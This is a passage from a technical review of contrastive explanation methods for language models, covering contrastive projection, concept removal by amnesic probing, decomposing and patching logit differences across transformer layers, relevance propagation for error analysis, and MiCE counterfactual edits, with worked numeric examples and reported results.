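*z*(*t*) − *z*(*f*) = *w*(*t*) · *h* − *w*(*f*) · *h* = *u* · *h*

where *u* = *w*(*t*) − *w*(*f*). The model prefers the target to the foil exactly when *u* · *h* is positive. A hidden vector may contain a thousand numbers, but this choice depends only on its component along the single direction *u*.

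The contrastive projection keeps that component and discards the rest:

*C*(*h*) = (*u* · *h* / *u* · *u*) *u*

In a hypothetical NLI model, the hidden vector has only two numbers, and for one sentence pair it is *h* = (3, 1). The target label is entailment and the foil is neutral.

| Label | Weights | Logit from *h* | Logit from *C*(*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 |
| Neutral | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 |
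| Contradiction | (0, 3) | 3 | 6 |

Here *u* is (1, 2), and *u* · *h* and *u* · *u* are both 5, so *C*(*h*) is (1, 2). The discarded part of *h*, (2, −1), had added 3 to the logits of both entailment and neutral. Removing it lowers both logits by 3 and leaves the gap between them at 5, much as Lipton's condition leaves out causes that the two outcomes share. Jacovi and colleagues say that discarding such parts doesn't influence the two logits, but strictly, it preserves only the gap between them.

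The discarded part had also lowered the contradiction logit, which is now the highest of the three. The projection therefore preserves only one comparison, and each new foil needs a new *u*. A classifier with 27 labels has 351 pairs, each with its own direction. Jacovi and colleagues leave contrasts with several foils at once to future work.

### What the projection leaves unchanged

Jacovi and colleagues measure the model's preference by the target's share of the two outputs' combined probability. They change the input or the hidden vector and calculate δ, the amount by which this share falls. The relative scorer for speech translation uses the same formula. The softmax normaliser cancels in the share, which leaves

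*p*(*t*) / [*p*(*t*) + *p*(*f*)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−*u* · *h*)]

This share is the logistic function of *u* · *h*. It is 0.5 when the two logits are equal and approaches 1 as the target's logit rises further above the other. In the invented example, *u* · *h* is 5 and the share is 0.993.

The projection cannot change this share, because

*u* · *C*(*h*) = (*u* · *h* / *u* · *u*)(*u* · *u*) = *u* · *h*

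Projecting the hidden vectors does not change δ. The paper's results for overlap, negation and gender therefore depend on the choice of δ as the measure and on how the researchers changed the input or the hidden vector, not on the projection.

The projection does matter if the measure includes the other labels. Jacovi and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. They replaced *h* with *C*(*h*) and measured how far the probabilities of all 27 professions moved, using a symmetric form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. When the model predicted "attorney", the divergence averaged 2.195 with "paralegal" as the foil and 0.528 with "DJ".

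This is probably because attorneys and paralegals both work in law, so projecting onto the direction that separates them discards the evidence of legal work that had helped to rule out other professions. The evidence that separates an attorney from a DJ probably rules out many other professions too, so that projection loses less. This experiment shows how much of the whole decision one contrast accounts for, but not which features of the biography matter.

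### A test with planted words

The simplest way to change the input is to replace a word with the mask token, a placeholder the model knows from pretraining. In one biography, of a medical student whose patient dies, the model predicted "physician", but the correct label was "surgeon". Among two-word phrases, masking "top medicine" mattered most when there was no foil, while masking "patients died" mattered most when the foil was "surgeon". It makes sense that "top medicine" dropped out, since surgeons also study medicine, but it is hard to say why "patients died" should favour a physician over a surgeon.

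Nobody knows in advance which words a model relies on, so Jacovi and colleagues also planted some. They added a word to the start of every hypothesis in MNLI, for example "Indeed" if the label was entailment and "Though" if it was neutral or contradiction. The planted word separates entailment from the other two labels but doesn't separate neutral from contradiction. They made similar datasets for contradiction and neutral, and trained a RoBERTa model on each of the three. All three models scored above 97% on test pairs with planted words, so they had evidently learned to use them.

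The researchers then masked each word of the hypothesis in turn and ranked the words by δ. The planted word should rank first if the marked label is the target or the foil, and another word should rank first otherwise. This was true in 98.45% of cases for the model with entailment marked, 96.9% for contradiction and 96.1% for neutral. Masking the planted word also had about 3 to 60 times more effect when the foil was the marked label than when it was the remaining label.

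This is good evidence that δ can distinguish between foils when the change is a masked word. But the case is easy because the planted word perfectly predicted the marked label. It also doesn't test removing a concept from the hidden vector, which is how Jacovi and colleagues studied overlap and gender.

### Removing a concept from the hidden vector

No single word carries overlap, so masking words can't remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing such a concept from the model's hidden vectors and checking whether the model does worse. They start with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from the hidden vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In BERT, for instance, a probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, yet removing this information from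 the last layer did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words.

The removal method comes from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). It works as follows for a concept that is either present or absent, such as overlap.

1. Collect hidden vectors for many sentence pairs and label each pair by whether it has overlap.
2. Train a linear probe to predict these labels. Its weights form a direction *v*.
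3. Replace each vector *h* with *h* − (*v* · *h* / *v* · *v*) *v*, which has no component along *v*. The probe now gives the same score to every pair.
4. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the more common label.

One round of removal is rarely enough because the concept usually affects several directions. Suppose the average hidden vector of pairs with overlap differs from that of other pairs by (2, 1), and the first probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing the direction (1, 0) still leaves a difference of (0, 1) for the next probe to find. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept if and only if the average vectors with and without it are equal. In this example, removing the direction (2, 1) would have made the averages equal in one round.

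The method removes only what a linear classifier can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of it on word embeddings to remove gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at recovering them fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The final layer of a classifier is linear, so it can't directly use what remains, but earlier layers feed into nonlinear ones. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

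Jacovi and colleagues remove a concept just before the final layer. The model may already have used the concept by then, so if removal has no effect, they can conclude only that the final layer did not use it.

### Overlap and negation in NLI

The NLI experiments used a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on MNLI, which was 90.1% accurate on the mismatched pairs. Jacovi and colleagues counted a pair as having overlap if all the content words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, in any order. This definition is looser than the heuristic in HANS because it ignores common words such as "the". It applies to 5.7% of the pairs. The table gives the average change in the target's share.

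| Concept | Target | Foil | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Entailment | Neutral | 0.433 |
| Overlap | Entailment | Contradiction | 0.006 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | Entailment | 0.195 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | 0.051 |

If entailment has 95% of the probability it shares with neutral, a drop of 0.433 leaves it with about 52%. Removing overlap had almost no effect on the choice between entailment and contradiction. This suggests that the final layer uses overlap to rule out neutral rather than to support entailment in general.

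That would make sense given how people write the sentences. A neutral hypothesis usually adds something the premise doesn't mention, which takes new words, whereas a contradiction can repeat the premise and add "not". If the list of common words includes "not", as such lists often do, the added word doesn't count against overlap. Of the MNLI test pairs with overlap, 63.7% are entailed, 29.6% are contradictions and 6.7% are neutral. But entailment is about twice as common as contradiction among these pairs, so a model that followed the frequencies should have shown a change larger than 0.006.

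HANS cannot show this difference because it counts neutral and contradiction as one label. A model that used overlap only to rule out neutral would have to use something else to choose entailment over contradiction, and its HANS score would not show what that was.

Removing negation from the hidden vector gave inconclusive results. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the model uses negation but that it is no longer detectable in the last layer. They instead rewrote 180 hypotheses by hand to include a negation without changing the meaning. The model had labelled half of the original pairs entailment and the other half neutral. "The street is crowded" became "The street is not empty", and "A man is moving on the water" became "A man is not sitting still on the water".

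These rewrites affected the choice between contradiction and entailment almost four times as much as the choice between contradiction and neutral. If the training data resemble the MNLI test pairs, there is little reason to expect this difference. Of the test pairs with a negated hypothesis, 61.0% are contradictions, 21.4% are entailed and 17.6% are neutral, so negation is about equally strong evidence against entailment and neutral. Some rewrites also changed the meaning slightly, since a street can be neither empty nor crowded. The figures for negation and overlap are not directly comparable, because the negation experiment added words to the input and the overlap experiment removed information from the hidden vector.

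Some concepts have a similar effect on both contrasts. Jacovi and colleagues also tried to remove whatever allows a hypothesis-only model to get a pair right. In MNLI, this changed entailment's share by −0.005 against contradiction and −0.031 against neutral. In SNLI, the changes were 0.505 and 0.463. The clues in SNLI hypotheses therefore seem to matter a great deal, and about equally with either foil.

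### Gender in biographies

Jacovi and colleagues also removed gender from the hidden vectors of the profession classifier, which was 87.5% accurate. The table shows the five pairs of professions with the largest effects. Each percentage is the share of men among the biographies for that profession.

| Target | Foil | Change in share | Profession favoured by "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal (9%) | Attorney (62%) | 0.804 | Attorney |
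| Professor (55%) | Teacher (41%) | 0.225 | Professor |
| Accountant (63%) | Psychologist (37%) | 0.108 | Accountant |
| Nurse (9%) | Physician (47%) | 0.084 | Physician |
| Teacher (41%) | Poet (53%) | 0.072 | Poet |

The last column comes from a separate calculation, because the sign of δ does not show which gender favoured the target. Concept removal leaves a vector that indicates neither "male" nor "female", so a fall in the target's share shows only that gender mattered. The researchers therefore compared *u* with the direction that represents "male". In all five pairs, "male" favours the profession with the larger share of men.

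The fall of 0.804 for paralegals is surprisingly large. The target's share can't exceed 1, so removing gender leaves "paralegal" with at most about 20% of the combined probability on average, and "attorney" with the rest. If gender had only broken a tie between two similar jobs, removing it should have left them about equally likely.

Masking people's names and pronouns had a much smaller effect. It reduced paralegal's share against attorney by 0.105, still far more than against any other profession. Masking may have had less effect partly because other words in a biography also indicate gender. But removing gender from the hidden vector may also have removed evidence that the person was a paralegal.

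### How far to trust concept removal

Any large change to a hidden vector can make a model worse, even if the model never used the concept being removed. Elazar and colleagues therefore also remove the same number of random directions. They conclude that the model used the concept only if removing the random directions does less harm. They also add the concept's correct label back to the altered vector, retrain the layer that follows and check whether accuracy recovers. Jacovi and colleagues report neither check for overlap or gender.

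The comparison with random directions can change the conclusion. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of Elazar and colleagues' experiments on BERT's word prediction. They compared the iterative method with mean projection, which removes the direction between each group's average vector and the average of the rest. BERT was 94% accurate before any removal, and the table shows its accuracy in percent afterwards.

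| Information removed | Method | Directions | Accuracy, chosen directions | Accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | Iterative | 779 | 9 | 5 |
| Grammatical relations | Mean projection | 41 | 79 | 94 |
| Detailed parts of speech | Iterative | 765 | 15 | 5 |
| Detailed parts of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65 | 94 |
| Broad parts of speech | Iterative | 240 | 73 | 90 |
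| Broad parts of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 87 | 94 |

For two of the three properties, the iterative method did less harm than random removal, so its results give no evidence that BERT used those two. But mean projection showed that BERT used all three, as did the method of *LEACE*, which equalises the averages with the smallest possible change to the vectors. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report figures from single runs, but say the repeat runs they tried gave similar results.

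The iterative method probably does less damage when it removes overlap or gender than when it removes grammatical relations. Grammatical relations have 41 categories, each of which adds a direction in every round, and the vectors in these BERT experiments have only 768 numbers. For phrase boundaries, which have two categories, Elazar and colleagues removed only 22 to 52 directions. But *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that for gender in word embeddings, a single mean projection worked about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and disturbed the other information less.

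Correlation between the concept and the label causes a more serious problem. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use features of the main task even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. This happens because training favours a wide margin between the two groups, and a correlated feature can widen it.

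Suppose a hidden vector consists of one number for the task and one for the concept, and the model uses only the task number. If the probe's direction is (1, 2) instead of (0, 1), removing it turns (1, 1) into (0.4, −0.2) and (1, −1) into (1.2, −0.6). Both vectors started with the same task number, but the task number now depends on the concept, so the removal has made the model sensitive to the concept when it wasn't before.

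Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNLI with negation. They trained a RoBERTa classifier to separate contradictions from other pairs, using training data in which negation did not vary, so the classifier could not learn to rely on it. They then used the iterative method to remove negation. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, accuracy eventually fell to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

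The overlap result could have the same cause. Pairs with overlap are rarely neutral, so a probe for overlap might partly detect the model's evidence against neutral. Even if the model never used overlap, removing that evidence would bring entailment and neutral closer together and could leave contradiction almost unaffected, as in the experiment. Similarly, a probe for gender might partly detect that someone is a paralegal, because 91% of the paralegals are women.

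Mean projection and *LEACE* wouldn't solve this. If pairs with overlap are more often entailed, their average vector also contains more evidence of entailment, and making the averages equal removes some of that evidence. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a variant that should help, which trains the probe in each round only on examples with the same task label. Among entailed pairs, for example, evidence that separates entailment from neutral should be much less useful for detecting overlap.

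Instead of removing a concept, researchers can also change the hidden vector so that it indicates the opposite value, for instance a plural subject rather than a singular one. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not "keys". They scored each method on completeness, *C* (how fully it changes the intended property), and selectivity, *S* (how little it changes others), and combined the scores into a measure of reliability:

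*R* = 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*)

Doing nothing is perfectly selective but has zero completeness, so its reliability is zero. No method was reliable in every layer, and removing a concept was far less reliable than switching it to the opposite value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, also warns that removal may leave some of the concept behind or affect others. For overlap, switching would mean making the hidden vector of a pair with overlap resemble that of a pair without it. This would also give δ a meaningful sign, although δ could still be misleading if the probe confused overlap with evidence against neutral.

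## Tracing the gap between two outputs through the layers

The direction *u*, the difference between the target's and the foil's output weights, shows which component of the last hidden vector sets the gap between their logits, but not which earlier parts of the network produced that component. BERT, GPT-2 and nearly all current language models are transformers, which build the last hidden vector by addition, so the gap can be divided among the parts that contributed to it.

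### Each part's share of the gap

A transformer keeps one vector for each token in the text. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds more to it. An attention head adds a weighted average of information from several positions, which is how one word can affect the processing of another. A feed-forward block adds a vector that it computes from one position alone. A language model predicts the next token from the running total at the last position:

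*h* = *e* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

Here *e* is the embedding of the last token, and each *c* is the vector that one head or block added.

Before the final layer, most transformers divide *h* by a number σ that measures its size. If σ keeps its value from the actual run, part *k*'s share of the gap is

*u* · *c*ₖ / σ

The shares of the embedding and all the parts add up to the gap, apart from a constant in some models.

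In this invented example, the output weights are (2, 1) for the target and (1, −1) for the foil, so *u* is (1, 2). The embedding is zero, and three parts add vectors that sum to (2, 2). The normalisation divides this sum by the root mean square of its entries, which is 2.

| Part | Vector added | Target's logit | Foil's logit | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (−1, 4) | 1 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
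| Head B | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feed-forward block | (2, −1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | (2, 2) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Head A favours the target, head B slightly favours the foil, and the feed-forward block raises both logits equally.

Removing a part can change the gap by more or less than the part's share. Without the feed-forward block, whose share was zero, the sum would be (0, 3), σ would be about 2.12 and the gap would fall from 3 to 2.83. In a real model, a more important difference is that later parts take the running total as their input, so removing an early head also changes what they add. The shares count only what each part adds directly.

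### From heads back to words

An attention head's vector is a sum, with one term for each position the head takes information from. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses this sum to divide each head's share among positions. It keeps the attention weights, which set how much each position counts in the sum, fixed at their values from the actual run. The simpler of its methods, Logit, adds up a position's shares over all layers and assigns the total to the word at that position.

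Logit assumes that the vector at a word's position still represents only that word, but attention heads in earlier layers have already mixed in information from other words. ALTI-Logit corrects this by estimating what fraction of each vector came from each input word. In one example, the model predicts "time", and the vectors at the positions of "upon" and the next word add 10 and 4 to its logit in one layer. "Upon" accounts for half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6, compared with 10 under Logit.

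These fractions don't depend on the foil. If "upon" supplied half of a vector but none of the part that separates the target from the foil, ALTI-Logit would still give it half the credit. The method also doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks' shares back to words.

Ferrando and colleagues compared both methods with contrastive versions of the gradient and erasure methods, using sentences in which a grammatical rule identifies the word that should determine the choice. An explanation scores 1 if it ranks this word first, ½ if it ranks it second, and so on. The table gives average scores for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights.

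| Choice | Logit | ALTI-Logit | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Erasure | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Karla could listen to herself/himself" | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Singular or plural noun after "this" or "these" and an adjective | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Singular or plural verb after a distracting noun | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
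| "Gerald is hated by the teachers/pie" | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| "Even Danielle also/ever leaves" | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The new methods did best on agreement between words, but the claim that they consistently beat the older ones is too strong. The gradient norm was clearly better in the last two rows, and both new methods did worse than a random ranking on the sentences with "even".

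These scores measure agreement with a rule of grammar, but a model may use other evidence. Ferrando and colleagues left out two sets of sentences for this reason. In "Many people have", for instance, a model could choose "have" because of either "many" or "people".

The same division works inside a feed-forward block, because the block's output is a sum of vectors from thousands of units. Ferrando and colleagues found a unit in GPT-2 that favours singular nouns after "this" or "that". After "William described this", for example, it favours "movie" over "movies". The unit adds to the gap directly, so a map of word scores would not show it.

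### Replacing one value at a time

Activation patching measures a part's effect by experiment. A researcher runs the model on an input *x* and on a matched input *x*′ that differs in one respect. The researcher then runs *x* again, but replaces one internal value with its value from *x*′ and lets the model finish. The effect of part *k* is

gap on *x* − gap on *x* with part *k* taken from *x*′

A large positive effect means that the part carried information that favoured the target and that *x*′ lacks.

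The best-known early case is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies GPT-2 small on sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The target is "Mary", the indirect object, and the foil is "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other, and the model gave the correct name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

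That figure compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name scores higher than every other token.

Wang and colleagues made the matched inputs from the same sentence template but used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. This removed the information needed for the task and left the grammar intact. Replacing a head's output with zeros gave noisier results, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on its usual average value.

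They also used a variant called path patching, which changes a head's output only along routes that reach the logits without passing through another attention head. This separates the head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. Three heads in the late layers had large positive effects. They put most of their attention on "Mary" and copied it to the output, so the researchers called them name movers. Two other heads reduced the gap, possibly to prevent the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

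Working backwards from the name movers, the researchers found heads that detect the second "John" and others that turn the name movers' attention away from it. Together, these heads find the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that is left. The full account covers 26 heads. When the researchers replaced the output of every other head with averages from the three-name sentences, 87% of the original gap remained.

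The procedure gives the right answer without working out who is giving something to whom, so it should fail if "Mary" also occurs twice. To test this, the researchers inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part in which John gives something away. The average gap fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of cases in which GPT-2 preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding another "John" instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is a clear case of using an internal explanation to predict where a model that is right for the wrong reason will fail, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the explanation.

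Patching can still underestimate a part's importance. When the researchers disabled all three name movers at once, the gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Dividing the gap would measure what the name movers added in the normal run, whereas disabling them measures how well the model performs without them. These backup heads also make it hard to know when an explanation is complete. The researchers searched for sets of heads to disable and found some for which the 26-head account and the whole model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap.

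### Passing the gap backwards

Patching needs a matched input for every question, which is easy to write for a template with two names but hard to write for an error in the middle of a long answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only the original input. It starts with the logit difference and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the values that produced it. The amount that reaches a value is its relevance.

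For a layer that adds up weighted inputs, the division follows each input's contribution:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) *R*ⱼ

Here *z*ᵢ is an input to the layer, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to output *j*, and *z*ⱼ is the value of that output. Suppose an output has a value of 4 and a relevance of 2, and its two inputs contributed 6 and −2 to its value. The inputs then receive relevances of 3 and −1, which still add up to 2. In practice, a tiny number added to *z*ⱼ prevents division by zero, and constants in the network absorb some of the relevance.

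Transformers also contain steps that are not weighted sums. The original LRP method for transformers passes relevance unchanged through each unit's activation function, and treats both the attention weights and the normalisation's standard deviation as constants. Because the attention weights are treated as constants, all the relevance goes to the information that a head copies from a position, and none goes to whatever made the head attend there. AttnLRP, a later variant, divides the relevance equally between the attention weight and the copied information, then traces the weight's half back to the vectors that determined the weight.

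The difference matters in the task with the two names. The name movers copy "Mary", but the second "John" directs them to it. Methods that treat attention weights as constants, including ALTI-Logit, cannot credit the second "John" for this. Logit and ALTI-Logit both scored a perfect 1 on this task in Ferrando and colleagues' comparison, but only because the test counted the earlier "Mary" as the evidence. Those explanations alone would not show a reader that the model was detecting repeated names.

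Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) show in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that LRP and AttnLRP both amount to gradient times input with a modified gradient, so they take about as much computation as ordinary gradient methods. The researchers also compared the methods on about 29,000 natural sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, using the logit difference between the verb's singular and plural forms.

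In an earlier, similar test, Ferrando and colleagues took the first subject in each sentence as the evidence, even when it belonged to another verb. With the correct subjects, ALTI-Logit's score for GPT-2 small was 0.81 instead of about 0.60. The table gives the corrected scores, on the same scale as before, for sentences where the model chose the right verb form.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
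|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient norm | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Random ranking | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

A different method performed best on each model, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. A method that works well on one model may therefore need retesting before anyone relies on it for another.

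### Why models made errors on standard tests

Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain errors on four widely used tests. Their target for each wrong answer was the first token at which it went wrong. Four language models independently proposed this token, and people checked the proposals that at least two models agreed on.

The foil was the most probable alternative that would lead to a correct answer. The researchers looked for it among the model's ten most probable tokens, then among those of a larger model. If they found none, they chose one by hand. The logit difference also had to exceed 1, meaning the model gave the target at least 2.7 times the foil's probability.

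| Test | Task | Model | Errors collected | No first wrong token found | No suitable foil found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3 0.6B | 265 | 0% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks that use simulated apps | Qwen3 4B | 300 | 5% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3 0.6B | 91 | 6.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3 0.6B | 270 | 43.3% | 36.8% |

In the main analysis, the researchers first examined the scores of the input tokens. If these were uninformative, they built an attribution graph, in which each node is the vector at one position after one layer, and each link shows how much relevance passes from one node to another. Tracing every node back separately would take too long, so they ran several copies of the input through the model together and traced a different node in each. For an input of 252 tokens, using eight copies cut the time from 1.26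 to 0.14 seconds. The gain was smaller for 1,508 tokens, from 6.2 to 2.7 seconds, and GAIA2 inputs are about eight times longer than that. To keep the graphs readable, the researchers removed weak nodes and links, along with anything that had no path to the final prediction.

In one IFEval error, the instructions asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, but Qwen3 0.6B put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instructions should have counted against the comma. It did in Qwen3 4B but not in the 0.6B model. The most common pattern in all four tests was too little weight on a relevant word. Models also often gave too much weight to an irrelevant one, especially in EvalPlus and GAIA2.

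The graphs helped explain some of the remaining errors. In one, a model had to repeat a request and then give its answer in double angle brackets. It repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First", the next word in the prompt, instead of the brackets. The input scores showed strong evidence for both. In the graph, the evidence for the brackets overtook the evidence for "First" at layer 16, but later layers added more evidence for "First", which shows where the model settled on the wrong token. The model probably just kept copying the prompt, but confirming that would take an experiment such as patching.

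### How often the explanations helped

Tan and colleagues report that the input scores alone explained most of the analysed errors in IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but that many MATH errors remained unexplained even with the graphs. In their detailed analysis of 57 errors from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the input scores were informative for 34 (60%).

About 23% of the errors collected from these three tests had a usable target and foil. If the 57 are typical of those, the input scores explained only about one in seven of all the errors collected.

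Whether an error counts as explained also depends on the reader's judgement. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on whether and how each error had been explained in 71% of cases for IFEval, 50% for MATH and 47% for EvalPlus. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of a set of 34 EvalPlus errors. Tan and colleagues' masking experiment gives firmer support, since hiding a couple of high-scoring tokens usually removed the error. But it tests whether those tokens supported the error, not whether the model gave too little weight to some other word.

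Many of the MATH errors depend on a calculation inside the network. In one, the model had written that 1.0175²⁰ was about 1.4, then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Explaining this choice may require tracing how the network computed the power. The graphs are too coarse to show this, because they represent the whole vector at a position as one node, while the calculation may take place among individual units. Tan and colleagues leave that analysis to future work.

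In another MATH error, most of the relevance came from the start-of-text marker and preferences built into the model, and very little came from the reasoning in the prompt. The maps of input scores leave out such markers when setting their scale, because the markers often score very high regardless of the text. A reader could therefore see a few highlighted words and miss that the model had mostly followed a default.

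Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval errors of the smallest one. The larger models usually preferred the foil, and their scores shifted towards it, including those for the words of the instructions. The researchers take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But part of the shift follows from the method, because the scores roughly add up to the logit difference. When a larger model prefers the foil, the total has to move towards the foil too. Only how the shift is spread across the words can indicate whether the model now follows the instructions, and even that doesn't rule out a shortcut involving the same words.

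### When the error began earlier

A contrast between two tokens takes everything before them as given, including what the model has written. If a mistaken assumption early in an answer leads to a wrong number later, a contrast at the number may correctly give the assumption a high score, but it will not show why the model made the assumption. Explaining that requires a second contrast at the earlier point, with its own target and foil.

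Some errors cannot be traced to a single token. Suppose a model must describe a three-day trip in at most 100 words and spends 80 of them on the first day. Each sentence is acceptable by itself, and the first token that breaks the rule is the start of word 101. If the foil is stopping there, the explanation might highlight the current sentence, because stopping would leave it unfinished. The real problem is that the first day's description is too long, although no token in it is wrong.

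Tan and colleagues select only cases where replacing one token is enough to repair the answer, which excludes most errors of this kind. This rule makes the explanations easier to interpret, but their success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well they explain errors that build up gradually. Even the first wrong token can be hard to locate. At least two of the four language models chose the same token in 57% of EvalPlus cases, 56% of MATH cases and 74% of IFEval cases. Allowing a difference of three tokens raised agreement to 87–89%.

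Tan and colleagues suggest contrasting whole phrases or reasoning steps, but this is more complicated than taking a logit difference. Once two continuations differ, the model computes their later tokens from different texts, so the gap between them no longer comes from a single hidden vector. An NLI classifier avoids this problem because it gives one label after one run, but a model that writes out its reasoning first does not, and its label may depend on a step it took hundreds of tokens earlier.

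## Finding the smallest edit that changes the answer

Word scores and internal traces explain an output while leaving the input as it is. Another approach is to change the input until the model gives the foil, and to read the change as the explanation. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to an input *x*, and *d* measures how much two texts differ, the task is to find the edited input *x*′ that solves

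minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = foil

Nobody can find the smallest edit exactly for ordinary text, because there are too many possible edits to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a film review of 230 tokens has about 11.5 million versions that differ in a single token, and far more that differ in two. MiCE, a method by Ross and colleagues, therefore uses a second language model, the editor, to propose promising edits to the input of the model being explained, the predictor.

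### Training an editor to write for a label

The editor is T5, a pretrained model that fills gaps in text. Without further training, it would probably fill the gaps in a favourable review with more praise, because praise suits the surrounding words. MiCE trains it to suit a given label as well, using the predictor's own training texts:

1. Rank the tokens by the gradient norm of the label's logit.
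2. Mask the highest-ranked tokens, between 20% and 55% of the text.
3. Put the label in front of the masked text.
4. Train the editor to restore the missing words.

If the text begins with "positive" and contains "the acting was ___", the editor learns to write something like "superb". The gradient norm identifies words the label is sensitive to, so knowing the label should help most in filling these gaps.

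### Searching for a small change

To explain a prediction, MiCE puts the foil in front of the text, masks the tokens with the highest gradient norms and has the editor write 15 new versions. A binary search between 0% and 55% sets the share of tokens to mask. If one of the versions makes the predictor give the foil, the search tries a smaller share, and otherwise a larger one. If no version gives the foil after four steps, MiCE keeps the three versions that give it the highest probability and edits those further, for at most three rounds. A later round can involve 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 versions. Editing one film review takes about 15 seconds on average.

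Ross and colleagues used three measures. The flip rate is the share of inputs for which MiCE finds an edit that produces the foil. Minimality is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the edited text, divided by the length of the original. Fluency is a pretrained model's average loss on the edited text divided by its average loss on the original, when the model predicts each token from the tokens around it. A fluency of 1 means the edited text is about as natural as the original.

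The edited text needs to be fluent because strange input can change a model's answer just by being strange. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in images, where a very subtle change can reverse a classifier's decision without revealing anything about the concepts the classifier relies on.

The table gives the results for three RoBERTa predictors. The foil was always the predictor's second most probable answer.

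| Task | Predictor's accuracy | Flip rate | Share of words changed | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 95.9% | 100% | 17.3% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 85.3% | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.97 |
| Reading comprehension, multiple choice (RACE) | 84% | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.98 |

The flip rate is a weak test on its own, because even T5 without fine-tuning flipped the prediction for 99.5% of the film reviews. Fine-tuning mainly makes the edits smaller. T5 changed 36.0% of the words without it, and 25.7% after fine-tuning on randomly masked words instead of words with high gradients.

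An edit that changes a third of a reading passage is a long explanation, and the reader has to guess which of the changes mattered. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are not strictly minimal, because part of an edit might have been enough to change the answer.

### Errors and artifacts that the edits exposed

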